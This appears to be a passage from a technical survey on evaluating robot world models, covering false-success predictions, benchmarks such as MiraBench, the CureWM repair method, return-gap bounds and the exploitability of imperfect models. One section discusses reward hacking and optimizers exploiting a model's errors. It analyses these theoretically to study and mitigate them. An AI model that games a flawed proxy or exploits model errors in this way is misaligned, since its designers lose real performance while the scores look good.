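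Most random plans are worse than the selected one, and some may be unsafe. Running a small share of them, drawn from candidates that pass a separate safety check, is enough. The results then apply only to candidates that pass the check.

### Choosing a policy or approving it

Li and colleagues want the model to rank policies correctly so that developers can see which version is better, and they state that they don't aim to reproduce real success rates. Ranking measures suit that purpose. A developer with 20 checkpoints and time to test two needs to know which two to test, and a constant overestimate of 20 points doesn't change that choice. Ranking measures also work when the model and the real test use different scales, such as partial progress in one and success in the other.

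The argument fails when the decision depends on a fixed standard. If a warehouse requires a success rate of 80%, the uniform model in the earlier example will correctly rank policy D first but predict a 90% success rate for it, and the warehouse will approve a robot that succeeds 70% of the time. The same error can mislead when a policy is compared with something the model didn't evaluate, such as a human worker or an older machine with a known success rate, or when training stops once the predicted rate reaches a target. All these decisions require the signed error, preferably for the specific policy being considered.

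Signed error also matters for ranking if it differs between policies, and a policy trained inside the model is the most likely to benefit.

It is sensible to let the model choose the policy and then use real trials to correct its forecast. This works like the combined estimator described in the section on the optimizer's curse. Suppose 1,000 imagined trials predict a success rate of 78% for the chosen policy. The designer runs 50 real trials and one imagined trial from the start image of each. In 6 pairs the imagined trial succeeds and the real one fails, and in 1 pair the reverse happens. The model therefore predicts a net 5 too many successes in 50 trials, or 10 percentage points, so the designer lowers the forecast to 68%.

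The corrected forecast has a 95% interval of about ±10 points. Without the model, 50 real trials give ±13 points, and reaching ±10 would take nearly 80. The more often imagined and real outcomes agree in individual trials, the fewer real trials are needed. The measures above don't capture this agreement because they all compare success rates. The 50 real trials must also be ones that weren't used to choose the policy.

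## Failing actions that the model predicts will succeed, 2026

A world model can predict a policy's success rate accurately without distinguishing good actions from bad ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of its trials, and its model predicts success for 80% of action sequences, regardless of the actions in them. The gap between predicted and realized returns is zero. But the model also predicts success for 80% of the sequences that fail, so a planner can't use it to avoid them.

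A more direct test looks only at failing actions:

1. Take a recorded action sequence that completed the task.
2. Alter it so that it should fail, for example by opening the gripper too early.
3. Run the altered sequence from the same start to confirm that it fails.
4. Give the model the same start and the altered actions, and see whether it predicts success.

The false-success rate, which several papers call "optimism", is the share of confirmed failures for which the model predicts success. It corresponds to f in the previous section's explanation of DreamTrue's baseline. The overall success rates of good policies reveal little about f. If f is 80% and a policy succeeds 95% of the time, false successes raise the predicted success rate by only 4 points, too little to detect in 50 real trials.

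### Why successful demonstrations lead to false successes

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations learns what usually happens in a scene and only weakly how the actions change it. They write the probability of a predicted video as proportional to

p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, actions)

If 99% of the recorded attempts in a scene succeed, the first factor favours success by 99 to 1. If the second factor favours failure by 10 to 1 for the altered actions, the combined odds are still 9.9 to 1 for success, a probability of about 91%. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the benchmark doesn't measure the two factors separately.

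In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a simplified predictor f(x, a), which estimates the chance of success from situation x and action a. If each situation in the data comes with only one action, π(x), then the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) fits the data as well as f does while ignoring the action. Adding failures from other situations doesn't change this. For example, if the recorded failures all involve cups on the left of the table, the model can learn that cups on the left lead to failure, whatever the action.

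A success and a failure from the same situation rule out the shortcut of ignoring the action. A predictor that ignores it can do no better than give each outcome a 50% chance, for a total logarithmic loss of 2 × log 2, or about 1.39, while one that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. The proof shows that ignoring the action is possible, but real networks may still learn the action's effects from similar situations.

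In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models predict the effects of contact poorly. They simulated robot grasps, many of them shifted, rotated or mistimed, and measured how far the predicted objects were from their true positions. The best of five models had only 10.4% less error than a baseline that repeats the first frame, and two had more error than that baseline. The predicted objects tended to stay put even when the gripper had pushed them. A lack of failure data may not fully explain these errors, because one model, Cosmos3 Nano, had only 9% more error on failure-related clips than on the others.

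### MiraBench

MiraBench tests whether a robot video model's predictions are physically coherent, follow the commanded actions, and show failure when the actions should fail. For the last test, called optimism bias detection, Yang and colleagues altered successful action sequences of GR-1, a humanoid robot, in six ways. Models that take text instead of motor commands received a description of the same mistake, such as a robot trying to lift an apple "using only 0.1 newton of grip force".

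The last column of this table comes from the later study by Xu and colleagues, who executed the same six kinds of alteration in simulation:

| Alteration | Change to the commands in MiraBench | Failures when executed by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient grip | Hand commands halved from 40% of the way through | 122 of 280 |
| Premature release | Hand commands cut to 2% while carrying | 140 of 280 |
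| Carry slip | Hand commands run ahead of the arm | 12 of 280 |
| Contact oscillation | Three cycles of shaking added to the arms | 74 of 280 |
| Wrist tilt | Both wrists turned by about 46° | 103 of 280 |
| Approach overshoot | Left arm commands multiplied by 1.3 | 33 of 280 |

Only 484 of the 1,680 altered sequences failed. Yang and colleagues assumed that all of theirs would fail and don't report running them to check. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so the failure rate in the first doesn't apply directly to the second. Still, a robot can plausibly hold a light object with half its usual grip, so some of MiraBench's false successes may be correct predictions.

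Human annotators judged whether the videos for altered actions still showed success:

| Model | Clips | False-success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B, a robot world model | 30 | 60.0% |
| Happy Horse, a commercial video generator | 29 | 37.9% |
| Wan2.1-14B, a general video generator | 29 | 0.0% |

With about 30 clips per model, the first two rates are uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Wan2.1's true rate could be as high as about 12%.

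Wan2.1's score of zero also doesn't mean that it predicts failures well. Yang and colleagues attribute its low bias to incapability. In one example, it failed to show the task being completed even with the original actions, so it had no success to repeat when the actions were altered. Their tables also conflict. Wan2.1 has the lowest visual quality in one and the highest in another, and the share of its videos that don't reflect the altered actions is 50.0% in one and 3.4% in the other. The results suggest that some models often predict success for actions meant to fail, but they can't be used to rank the models.

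In a larger comparison of 12 model configurations, a vision-language model checked seven late frames from the original and altered predictions. A prediction counted as biased if the outcomes looked alike in most of these frames. The share of biased predictions ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%.

Further training of DreamDojo-2B on GR-1 data raised its completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92% and its share of biased predictions from 51.3% to 76.9%. This fits the idea that successful demonstrations train a model to predict success. But the 14-billion-parameter version's share of biased predictions stayed at 87.2%. The automatic judge checks only whether two outcomes look alike, so the smaller model may have seemed less biased before the further training because its videos were erratic.

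### Telling success from failure

A model can get a perfect false-success rate by predicting failure every time. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured whether it could tell successes from failures. Their main tests used Cosmos Policy, which predicts a robot's actions, the resulting images and a value for how well the task will go. They used three main measures:

- The *false-success rate* is the share of confirmed failures with a predicted value above 0.5.
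- The *success-failure value gap* is the average of V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻), where a⁺ is a successful action sequence and a⁻ a failing one from the same situation x.
- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

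They also counted false alarms, which are successes with a value of 0.5 or less. Here are four invented models, each of which gives all successes one value and all failures another:

| Value for successes | Value for failures | False-success rate | False alarms | Value gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 0.2 | 1 |
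| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8 | 1 |

The first two models' predictions are equally uninformative about the actions, although their false-success rates are at opposite extremes. The third model ranks every success above every failure, but its values are too low for a threshold of 0.5.

### CureWM

Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, repairs a released model by training it further on altered actions:

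1. Divide a successful demonstration into approach, grasp, carry and place phases.
2. Apply one of the six alterations at several strengths, and leave all earlier actions unchanged.
3. Execute each version from the original start, in simulation or on a robot, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Keep a type of alteration only if its failure rate never falls as the alteration gets stronger.
5. Add both the failures and the surviving successes to the original training data.
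6. Fine-tune the whole model with its original training objective. Failures get a target value of zero.

For LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, this produced 242 failures and 580 successes, including a few repeats, all from the LIBERO-Goal tasks. The baseline model trained for the same number of steps on only the official data. Those data already contained 300 failures, and repeating them more often left the false-success rate at 78.3%.

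Each cell shows the baseline first and CureWM second:

| Task group | False-success rate | False alarms | Value gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.55% → 30.17% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.03% → 47.68% | 36.3% → 35.0% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.85% → 37.41% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.466 → 0.587 |
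| LIBERO-10 | 2.51% → 2.51% | 99.1% → 99.4% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.483 → 0.493 |

On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline was no better than guessing, while CureWM ranked a success above a failure about three times out of four. CureWM also did better than the baseline on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, although it had not trained on altered actions from either group.

A low false-success rate can be misleading. On LIBERO-10, the model's rate was only 2.51%, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of the successes. It gave nearly everything a low value and could not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

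The threshold of 0.5 may be part of the reason. The training targets discount a success by γ = 0.99 for each remaining step, so the predicted value is not a calibrated probability of success. The correct value for a success 100 steps away is about 0.37, so even a perfect model's prediction would be classified as a failure. LIBERO-10's tasks are longer than the others, so this may affect them more. But the threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.493, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

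Another experiment shows why the outcomes need checking. Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model had a false-success rate of 10.3% on the failures in its training data, lower than CureWM's 16.9%. But its average value for successful actions was only 0.147, and its value gap on new test sequences was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM.

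### How far the repair extends

The LIBERO-Goal result of 30.17% was the best of four CureWM training runs. The other three gave 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%, so the average of about 38% is a better estimate of the method's performance.

AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for insufficient grip, from 0.57 to 0.78 for premature release and from 0.41 to 0.72 for wrist tilt, but barely changed for the other three types of alteration. For wrist tilt, false alarms also rose from 35.0% to 68.4%, so the model had partly learned to predict failure whenever the wrist was tilted.

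Xu and colleagues also left out one type of alteration at a time during training and tested the model on that type. The false-success rate still fell from 51.6% to 22.6% in one group of 31 premature releases, but it rose from 57.6% to 69.7% in one group of 33 wrist tilts. Training on some types of alteration therefore doesn't reliably reduce false successes on others.

Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations missing from the official training data, and those 53 came from just three demonstrations. On them, the rate was 28.3% for the baseline and 11.3% for CureWM.

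### Tests on a robot arm

Xu and colleagues also tested CureWM on a Franka robot arm that picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere. They used the video model Ctrl-World, which doesn't predict a value, so they compared its last predicted images with recorded images of a real success and a real failure. They counted a prediction as success-like if a compressed version of it was closer to the success than to the failure.

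In two evaluations with 15 failing sequences each, 27 of the baseline's 30 predictions were success-like, compared with 10 of CureWM's. AUROC, based on the distance to the recorded success, was 0.67 for the baseline and 0.90 for CureWM. CureWM had trained on 145 recorded sequences and the baseline on 31, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Adding CureWM's 24 successful altered sequences to the baseline's data left all 15 of its predictions in the first evaluation success-like.

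The image comparison seems to overstate optimism. Three people watched the first evaluation's videos from CureWM and from the model before repair, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of the unrepaired model's 15 videos of failing actions, while the image comparison gave 13. For CureWM, they saw success in none, while the image comparison gave 6. CureWM did better than the unrepaired model by both measures, but the raters did not judge the baseline. Repair on the cup task was also not shown to help with picking up cubes.

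### Altered actions or the policy's own failures

A simpler way to get failures is to run the policy and keep the episodes in which it fails. Xu and colleagues ran 8,000 episodes on LIBERO-Goal and got 238 failures. They then trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered actions, with the same number per task. Both models also received the same 580 successful altered sequences and trained for 7,500 steps:

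| Training data | False-success rate | Average value, failures | Average value, successes | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With the policy's failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered actions that failed | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's failures lowered the values of good and bad actions almost equally, so their effect was mostly pessimism. The altered actions mainly lowered the values of failures. This may be because an altered sequence matches its successful partner up to the mistake, while the policy's failures differed from comparable successes from the first action. Xu and colleagues caution that the two sets of failures also differed in type, timing and variety.

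The test also favoured altered actions, because all its failures came from the same six types of alteration. The researchers did not run the reverse test, on new failures of the policy itself. Those failures matter more for the policy's return gap, and DAgger, Ross and Bagnell's method, collects them.

Zhao and colleagues' results also support training on both failures and successes. They fine-tuned models on simulated grasps, nearly half of them from failed attempts, and added training objectives that focus on objects and contact. Cosmos3 Nano then predicted how the outcomes of two actions differ with 43.3% less error. Failed grasps taught the model how objects respond to contact, while successful ones were best for teaching it that a held object stays held. The method doesn't work for every model, as DreamDojo's error in object positions rose by about 21%.

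### Better predictions, but not better control

CureWM did not improve the robots' task success, which averaged 96.55% across the four LIBERO groups, compared with 96.80% for the baseline and 98.65% for the released model. The released model left little room for improvement, but having the agent generate several candidate actions and choose the one with the highest predicted value also produced no clear gain.

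In RoboCasa, a simulation of household tasks, training on altered grasps sometimes made the robot perform worse. The value gap roughly quadrupled, from 0.017 to 0.067, but successful drawer openings fell from 28 of 30 to 17, and successful door closings fell from 30 of 30 to 23. Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training on failed sequences may also teach it to act badly. When the researchers kept it from learning to imitate the failed actions, successful drawer openings rose to 20 and door closings to 30, but the value gap fell to 0.031. More training also restored most of the lost performance.

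### What the test says about the return gap

If a policy succeeds with probability x, and the model has a false-success rate f and a false-alarm rate m on that policy's plans, its return gap is

f × (1 − x) − m × x

The table applies the two LIBERO-Goal models' rates to three hypothetical policies, counting a value above 0.5 as a predicted success:

| Real success rate | Gap with the baseline | Gap with CureWM |
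|---|---|---|
| 40% | +35 points | +3 points |
| 70% | +2 points | −18 points |
| 95% | −25 points | −35 points |

For the policy that succeeds 70% of the time, the baseline's return gap is close to zero even though it can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. CureWM distinguishes them much better, but its predicted success rate is 18 points too low. A model with a smaller return gap is therefore not necessarily better at distinguishing good actions from bad ones.

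The table also assumes that f and m stay the same for every policy, which is unlikely once a policy has trained against the model. Researchers choose the alterations in these tests in advance, while an optimizer searches for whatever the model overrates. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans that would all fail, and the model has a false-success rate of 1%. The model will predict success for about ten of the plans, and the planner will pick one of them, so the false-success rate is 100% for the chosen plan, compared with 1% over all the plans.

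A high false-success rate can also be harmless if the policy never makes the mistakes in the test. Altering the optimized policy's successful runs, instead of human demonstrations, would bring the test closer to the states where the policy relies on the model. But the test would still cover only mistakes the researchers had thought of.

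## When a wrong prediction changes which policy is chosen, 2026

A forecast that is too high matters in itself when a decision depends on a fixed standard, such as the warehouse's required success rate of 80%. When the decision is which policy to use, a return gap does harm only if it leads to choosing a worse one. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't determine whether it does harm.

### The return lost by a wrong choice

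Let π̂ again be the policy with the highest imagined return and π* the truly best one. Every realized return equals the imagined return minus the gap, so the return lost by choosing π̂, or its shortfall, is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Δ(π̂) − Δ(π*) − (Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π*))

The last bracket is the lead that the model predicts for π̂ over π*. It can't be negative, because π̂ has the highest imagined return. Leaving it out gives a bound:

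J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Δ(π̂) − Δ(π*)

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) takes the same steps and then replaces each gap with its absolute value. This suits a worst-case guarantee, but it discards the signs. If a model adds 20 points to every policy's return, both gaps are +20 and their difference is zero, so the agent loses nothing. The absolute values add up to 40, so a bound based on them would allow a loss of 40 points.

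Here is an invented model with much smaller gaps:

| Policy | Imagined return | Realized return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen policy | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| Best policy | 60 | 62 | −2 |

The agent loses 2 points, which is the bound of 3 minus the predicted lead of 1. Most of the error is in the forecast for the policy the agent did not run, so a designer who measured only the chosen policy would find a gap of +1 and conclude that the model was nearly perfect.

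Computing the loss therefore requires Δ(π*) as well as the chosen policy's gap, but nobody knows which policy is π*. The exact formula also holds with any rival policy in place of π*, so a designer can run a few rivals and measure their realized returns. The chosen policy is better than a rival whenever its predicted lead exceeds its gap minus the rival's gap. When the rival is a comparison policy, this difference in gaps is the excess gap. These trials can reveal a loss, but an untested policy might still be better than the chosen one.

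### Exploitation as a reversed preference

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this kind of error into a definition. A learned model of the dynamics is exploitable if the policies under consideration include two, π and π′, for which

Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) and J(π) < J(π′)

Predicted and realized returns use the same reward function, and ties don't count as reversals. By this definition, the model in the table is exploitable, but a model that adds 20 points to every return is not. The definition doesn't require optimism, because a reversal can come entirely from underestimating the better policy's return.

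The definition mirrors an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent does well on a flawed reward function and badly on the designer's real goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a true reward function and its stand-in, or proxy, hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

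For every exploitable model, some wrong reward function reverses the ranking of the same two policies under the true dynamics. The converse is false, because a wrong reward function can also reverse rankings that no error about the dynamics could. Suppose one policy always presses a red button, another always presses a blue one, and only the red button earns a reward. A reward function that rewards blue instead reverses the ranking. An error about the dynamics can't, because the true reward depends only on the button pressed, not on the state.

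### Why reversed pairs almost always exist

The theorems in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* exclude models that predict the same return for every policy and models that rank all policies exactly as the true dynamics do. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the policies' true returns are not all equal.

Under these assumptions, every remaining model is exploitable if the agent may use non-stationary policies, which can change their rule from one step to the next. The proof relies on mixing policies, which can turn a tie in predicted returns into a reversed ranking. Suppose the model predicts a return of 50 for both A and B, while their true returns are 60 and 50. A third policy, C, has a predicted return of 80 and a true return of 0. Following B with a probability of 90% and C with a probability of 10% gives a predicted return of 53 and a true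 return of 45. The model ranks this mixture above A, although A's true return is 15 points higher.

This argument fails for stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step, because their returns don't change in proportion to their action probabilities. The result still holds for any set of stationary policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy and all others with nearly the same action probabilities.

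The intuition comes from gradients, the directions in which the imagined and the realized return rise fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, x and y:

| Change | Imagined return | Realized return |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x by 0.01 | +2 | +1 |
| Raise y by 0.01 | +1 | +2 |
| Raise x by 0.01 and lower y by 0.01 | +1 | −1 |

The model correctly predicts that raising either probability helps, but it mispredicts whether trading one for the other helps, so the policies before and after the trade form a reversed pair. Such a trade exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. The paper proves that if the gradients point the same way throughout an open set, the model ranks all policies correctly.

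The problem remains even when only good policies are considered. The result also covers the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

The theory is less informative when a developer chooses from a finite set, such as 20 checkpoints. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies always allows a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, for example by adding ties, without reversing the order of any pair. The 2026 paper adds a condition that their proof needs. No such guarantee exists for world models.

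The counterexample has three policies: one earns the full reward at every step, one earns it in only one of two states, and one never earns any. Every model ranks them in that order, so there can't be a model that ranks them differently without reversing a pair. But no model is exploitable on this set either, so the missing guarantee doesn't mean that a world model must misorder a finite set of policies.

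### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines a relaxed version. A model is ε-exploitable if it reverses two policies and both the predicted and the true difference between them exceed ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, is no larger than the safe horizon

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

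Here δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is ½ × (2 + √400) = 11 steps, which allows a γ of up to about 0.909. The highest possible return is then 11, so the theorem rules out reversals of more than 1 point, or about 9% of that maximum. With γ = 0.99, the same tolerance would require a δ of about 0.0001.

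The proof resembles the one for the bound on lost return. If the model reverses the order of two policies, and both their predicted returns and their true returns differ by more than ε, then their gaps differ by more than 2ε, and at least one gap is larger than ε in size. So it is enough to show that no policy's gap exceeds ε. Lobel and Parr's sharper version of the simulation lemma limits the gaps. Older versions add the same possible error at every step, as if a rollout that had already gone wrong could go wrong again. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and correct rewards, they allow a gap of 99 points out of a possible 100, while Lobel and Parr's version allows about 50.

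The agent can lose more than the tolerance ε. With ε = 1, the definition excludes a pair of policies in which the model predicts a return 0.1 points higher for one, but the other is truly better by 1.5. Within the safe horizon, each gap is at most ε, so by the bound on lost return the agent can lose at most 2ε.

The formula is hard to apply to neural world models because δ is a worst case. In the wall example, the model is completely wrong about one state-action pair in 1,000, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. In a deterministic environment, a model that predicts a single next state and is off by a millimetre also has δ = 1, because δ measures total variation distance, which ignores the size of the miss.

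The limit is exact in a constructed example, but other models can be far from it. The paper compares models of a three-state environment with γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10:

| δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The model with the largest δ had a much smaller reversal than the model with a δ of 0.64, so δ is a poor guide to how badly a particular model misorders policies.

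### From a reversed pair to a real loss

These theorems show that a reversed pair exists, but not that an optimizer will choose the worse policy in it. In the example with x and y, an optimizer that follows the model's gradient raises x twice as fast as y. Raising x by 0.02 and y by 0.01 adds 5 points to the imagined return and 4 to the realized return. If both probabilities can rise to their maximum and the effects stay the same, the optimizer finds the policy with the highest realized return, even though the model is exploitable. If x and y must add up to 1, the optimizer raises x and lowers y, and every such step reduces the realized return.

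The harm from a reversed pair therefore depends on which policies are available and which of them the search reaches. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path of optimization, and they call their definitions conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition of hackability "particularly strict". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* likewise lists its binary definition as a limitation and expresses doubt that small, rare reversals matter for safety. The theorems are a good reason not to expect an imperfect model to rank policies perfectly, but they don't establish how often a trained agent will lose reward, or how much.

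### Certifying a choice from recorded data

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, ask whether the training data alone can show that a model may be trusted to rank actions. Their method, CURE (a different method from CureWM), computes a certificate for the chosen action against each alternative b:

certificate = predicted lead over b − e × d

The quantity e is the model's typical error on held-out recordings, excluding any error that all actions share. A model whose only error is adding 20 points to every prediction therefore has an e of zero. The factor d measures how poorly the recordings cover the two actions. If the chosen action makes up a share p of the recordings and the alternative a share q, then d = √(1/p + 1/q). The product e × d limits how far the two actions' gaps can differ, so the certificate estimates the bound on lost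 return without new trials.

Suppose the predicted lead is 0.3 and e is 0.05. If each action makes up 12.5% of the recordings, d is 4 and the certificate is +0.1. If the alternative makes up only 1% and the chosen action still makes up 12.5%, d is about 10.4 and the certificate is −0.22, so the data can't support the choice. CURE classifies a decision as trustworthy if no certificate falls below a small negative tolerance.

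Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that pushes blocks across a table. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same share of decisions by the pixel accuracy of their videos was worse than selecting at random, with an average regret of 0.49 for the selected decisions and 0.26 for the others.

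The certificate is cautious enough to reject many good decisions. When a quarter of the recordings departed from the robot's default action, nearly all decisions were good, but only 37% passed. When 0.5% of the recordings departed from it, 4% passed. The certificate works partly by detecting datasets that are too narrow, but it also separated better decisions from worse ones made by the same model, with a rank correlation of −0.40 between certificate and regret.

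With the narrowest data, 300 new recordings of missing actions, chosen by CURE, cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Recording the model's highest-ranked action in each scene cut it to 0.34, and recording where the model was most uncertain cut it to 0.38. Choosing actions uniformly did nearly as well as CURE, at 0.31, because almost every action lacked data.

So recorded data can identify some decisions that are safe to trust. But each decision in these tests was a single action played out over a whole video, and the main planner stayed close to the recorded behaviour, so the results may not extend to a policy trained inside the model. The check on individual decisions also covers only alternatives with enough data, so an action missing from the recordings could have been better.

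### How large the predicted lead is

A large predicted lead is harder to reverse than a small one, because the prediction errors for the two options have to differ by more than the lead. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a larger lead helps. Their agent is a language model that plays text games. A world model predicts what the agent will observe after each candidate action, and a second network, the critic, estimates the chance of success from there. During training, the researchers regularly returned to an earlier step of an episode, tried a different action and played on to the end, which showed how both actions turned out.

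Late in training in ScienceWorld, a game of elementary science tasks, the action with the higher predicted value had the better outcome in 84% of the pairs where the gap between predicted values was in roughly the top fifth. For smaller gaps, the figures were 55% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These percentages count only pairs in which one action led to success and the other to failure. Even among the pairs with the largest margins, about a third had different outcomes. Across all pairs in that group, the preferred action did better in about 28%, worse in about 5%, and equally well in the rest.

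The 84% also depends heavily on predictions that an action will end the episode. Choosing the wrong object ends a ScienceWorld task at once, and the world model often predicted this. When it predicted that one of the two actions would end the episode, the ranking was right 95% of the time. When the critic evaluated both actions, the ranking was right in 67% of the pairs with the largest margins. In the household game ALFWorld, where observations never report an ending, accuracy on the pairs with the largest margins was 60–66%.

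Gao and colleagues use these outcomes to decide how much the agent should learn from each comparison. They give more weight to groups of margins that have recently predicted real outcomes well. In ScienceWorld, with one training run per method, the agent reached a success rate of 54.9% with these weights, 48.6% when it used only the largest margins, and 44.0% when every comparison counted fully.

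*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested robot planning by scoring 16 candidate action sequences in each of 48 starting states. The ranking could change the result in only six states, because in the other 42 all candidates succeeded or all failed. In the six states where ranking mattered, the learned value ranked a success above a failure 54% of the time on average, but six states are too few to distinguish this from guessing or from a moderately useful ranking.

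A large predicted margin is weaker evidence once an optimizer has searched for it. In the wall example, the model predicted a lead of 40 percentage points for the wall over the door, and all of it was error. Gao and colleagues compared only actions that the agent proposed, and they kept retraining the world model on new experience. In a run with a frozen world model, the largest margins were right in only 53–64% of pairs late in training, compared with 88–93% in a matching run with updates. The frozen model's predictions also became less accurate as the agent's behaviour changed, so the decline may reflect unfamiliar situations as well as exploitation.
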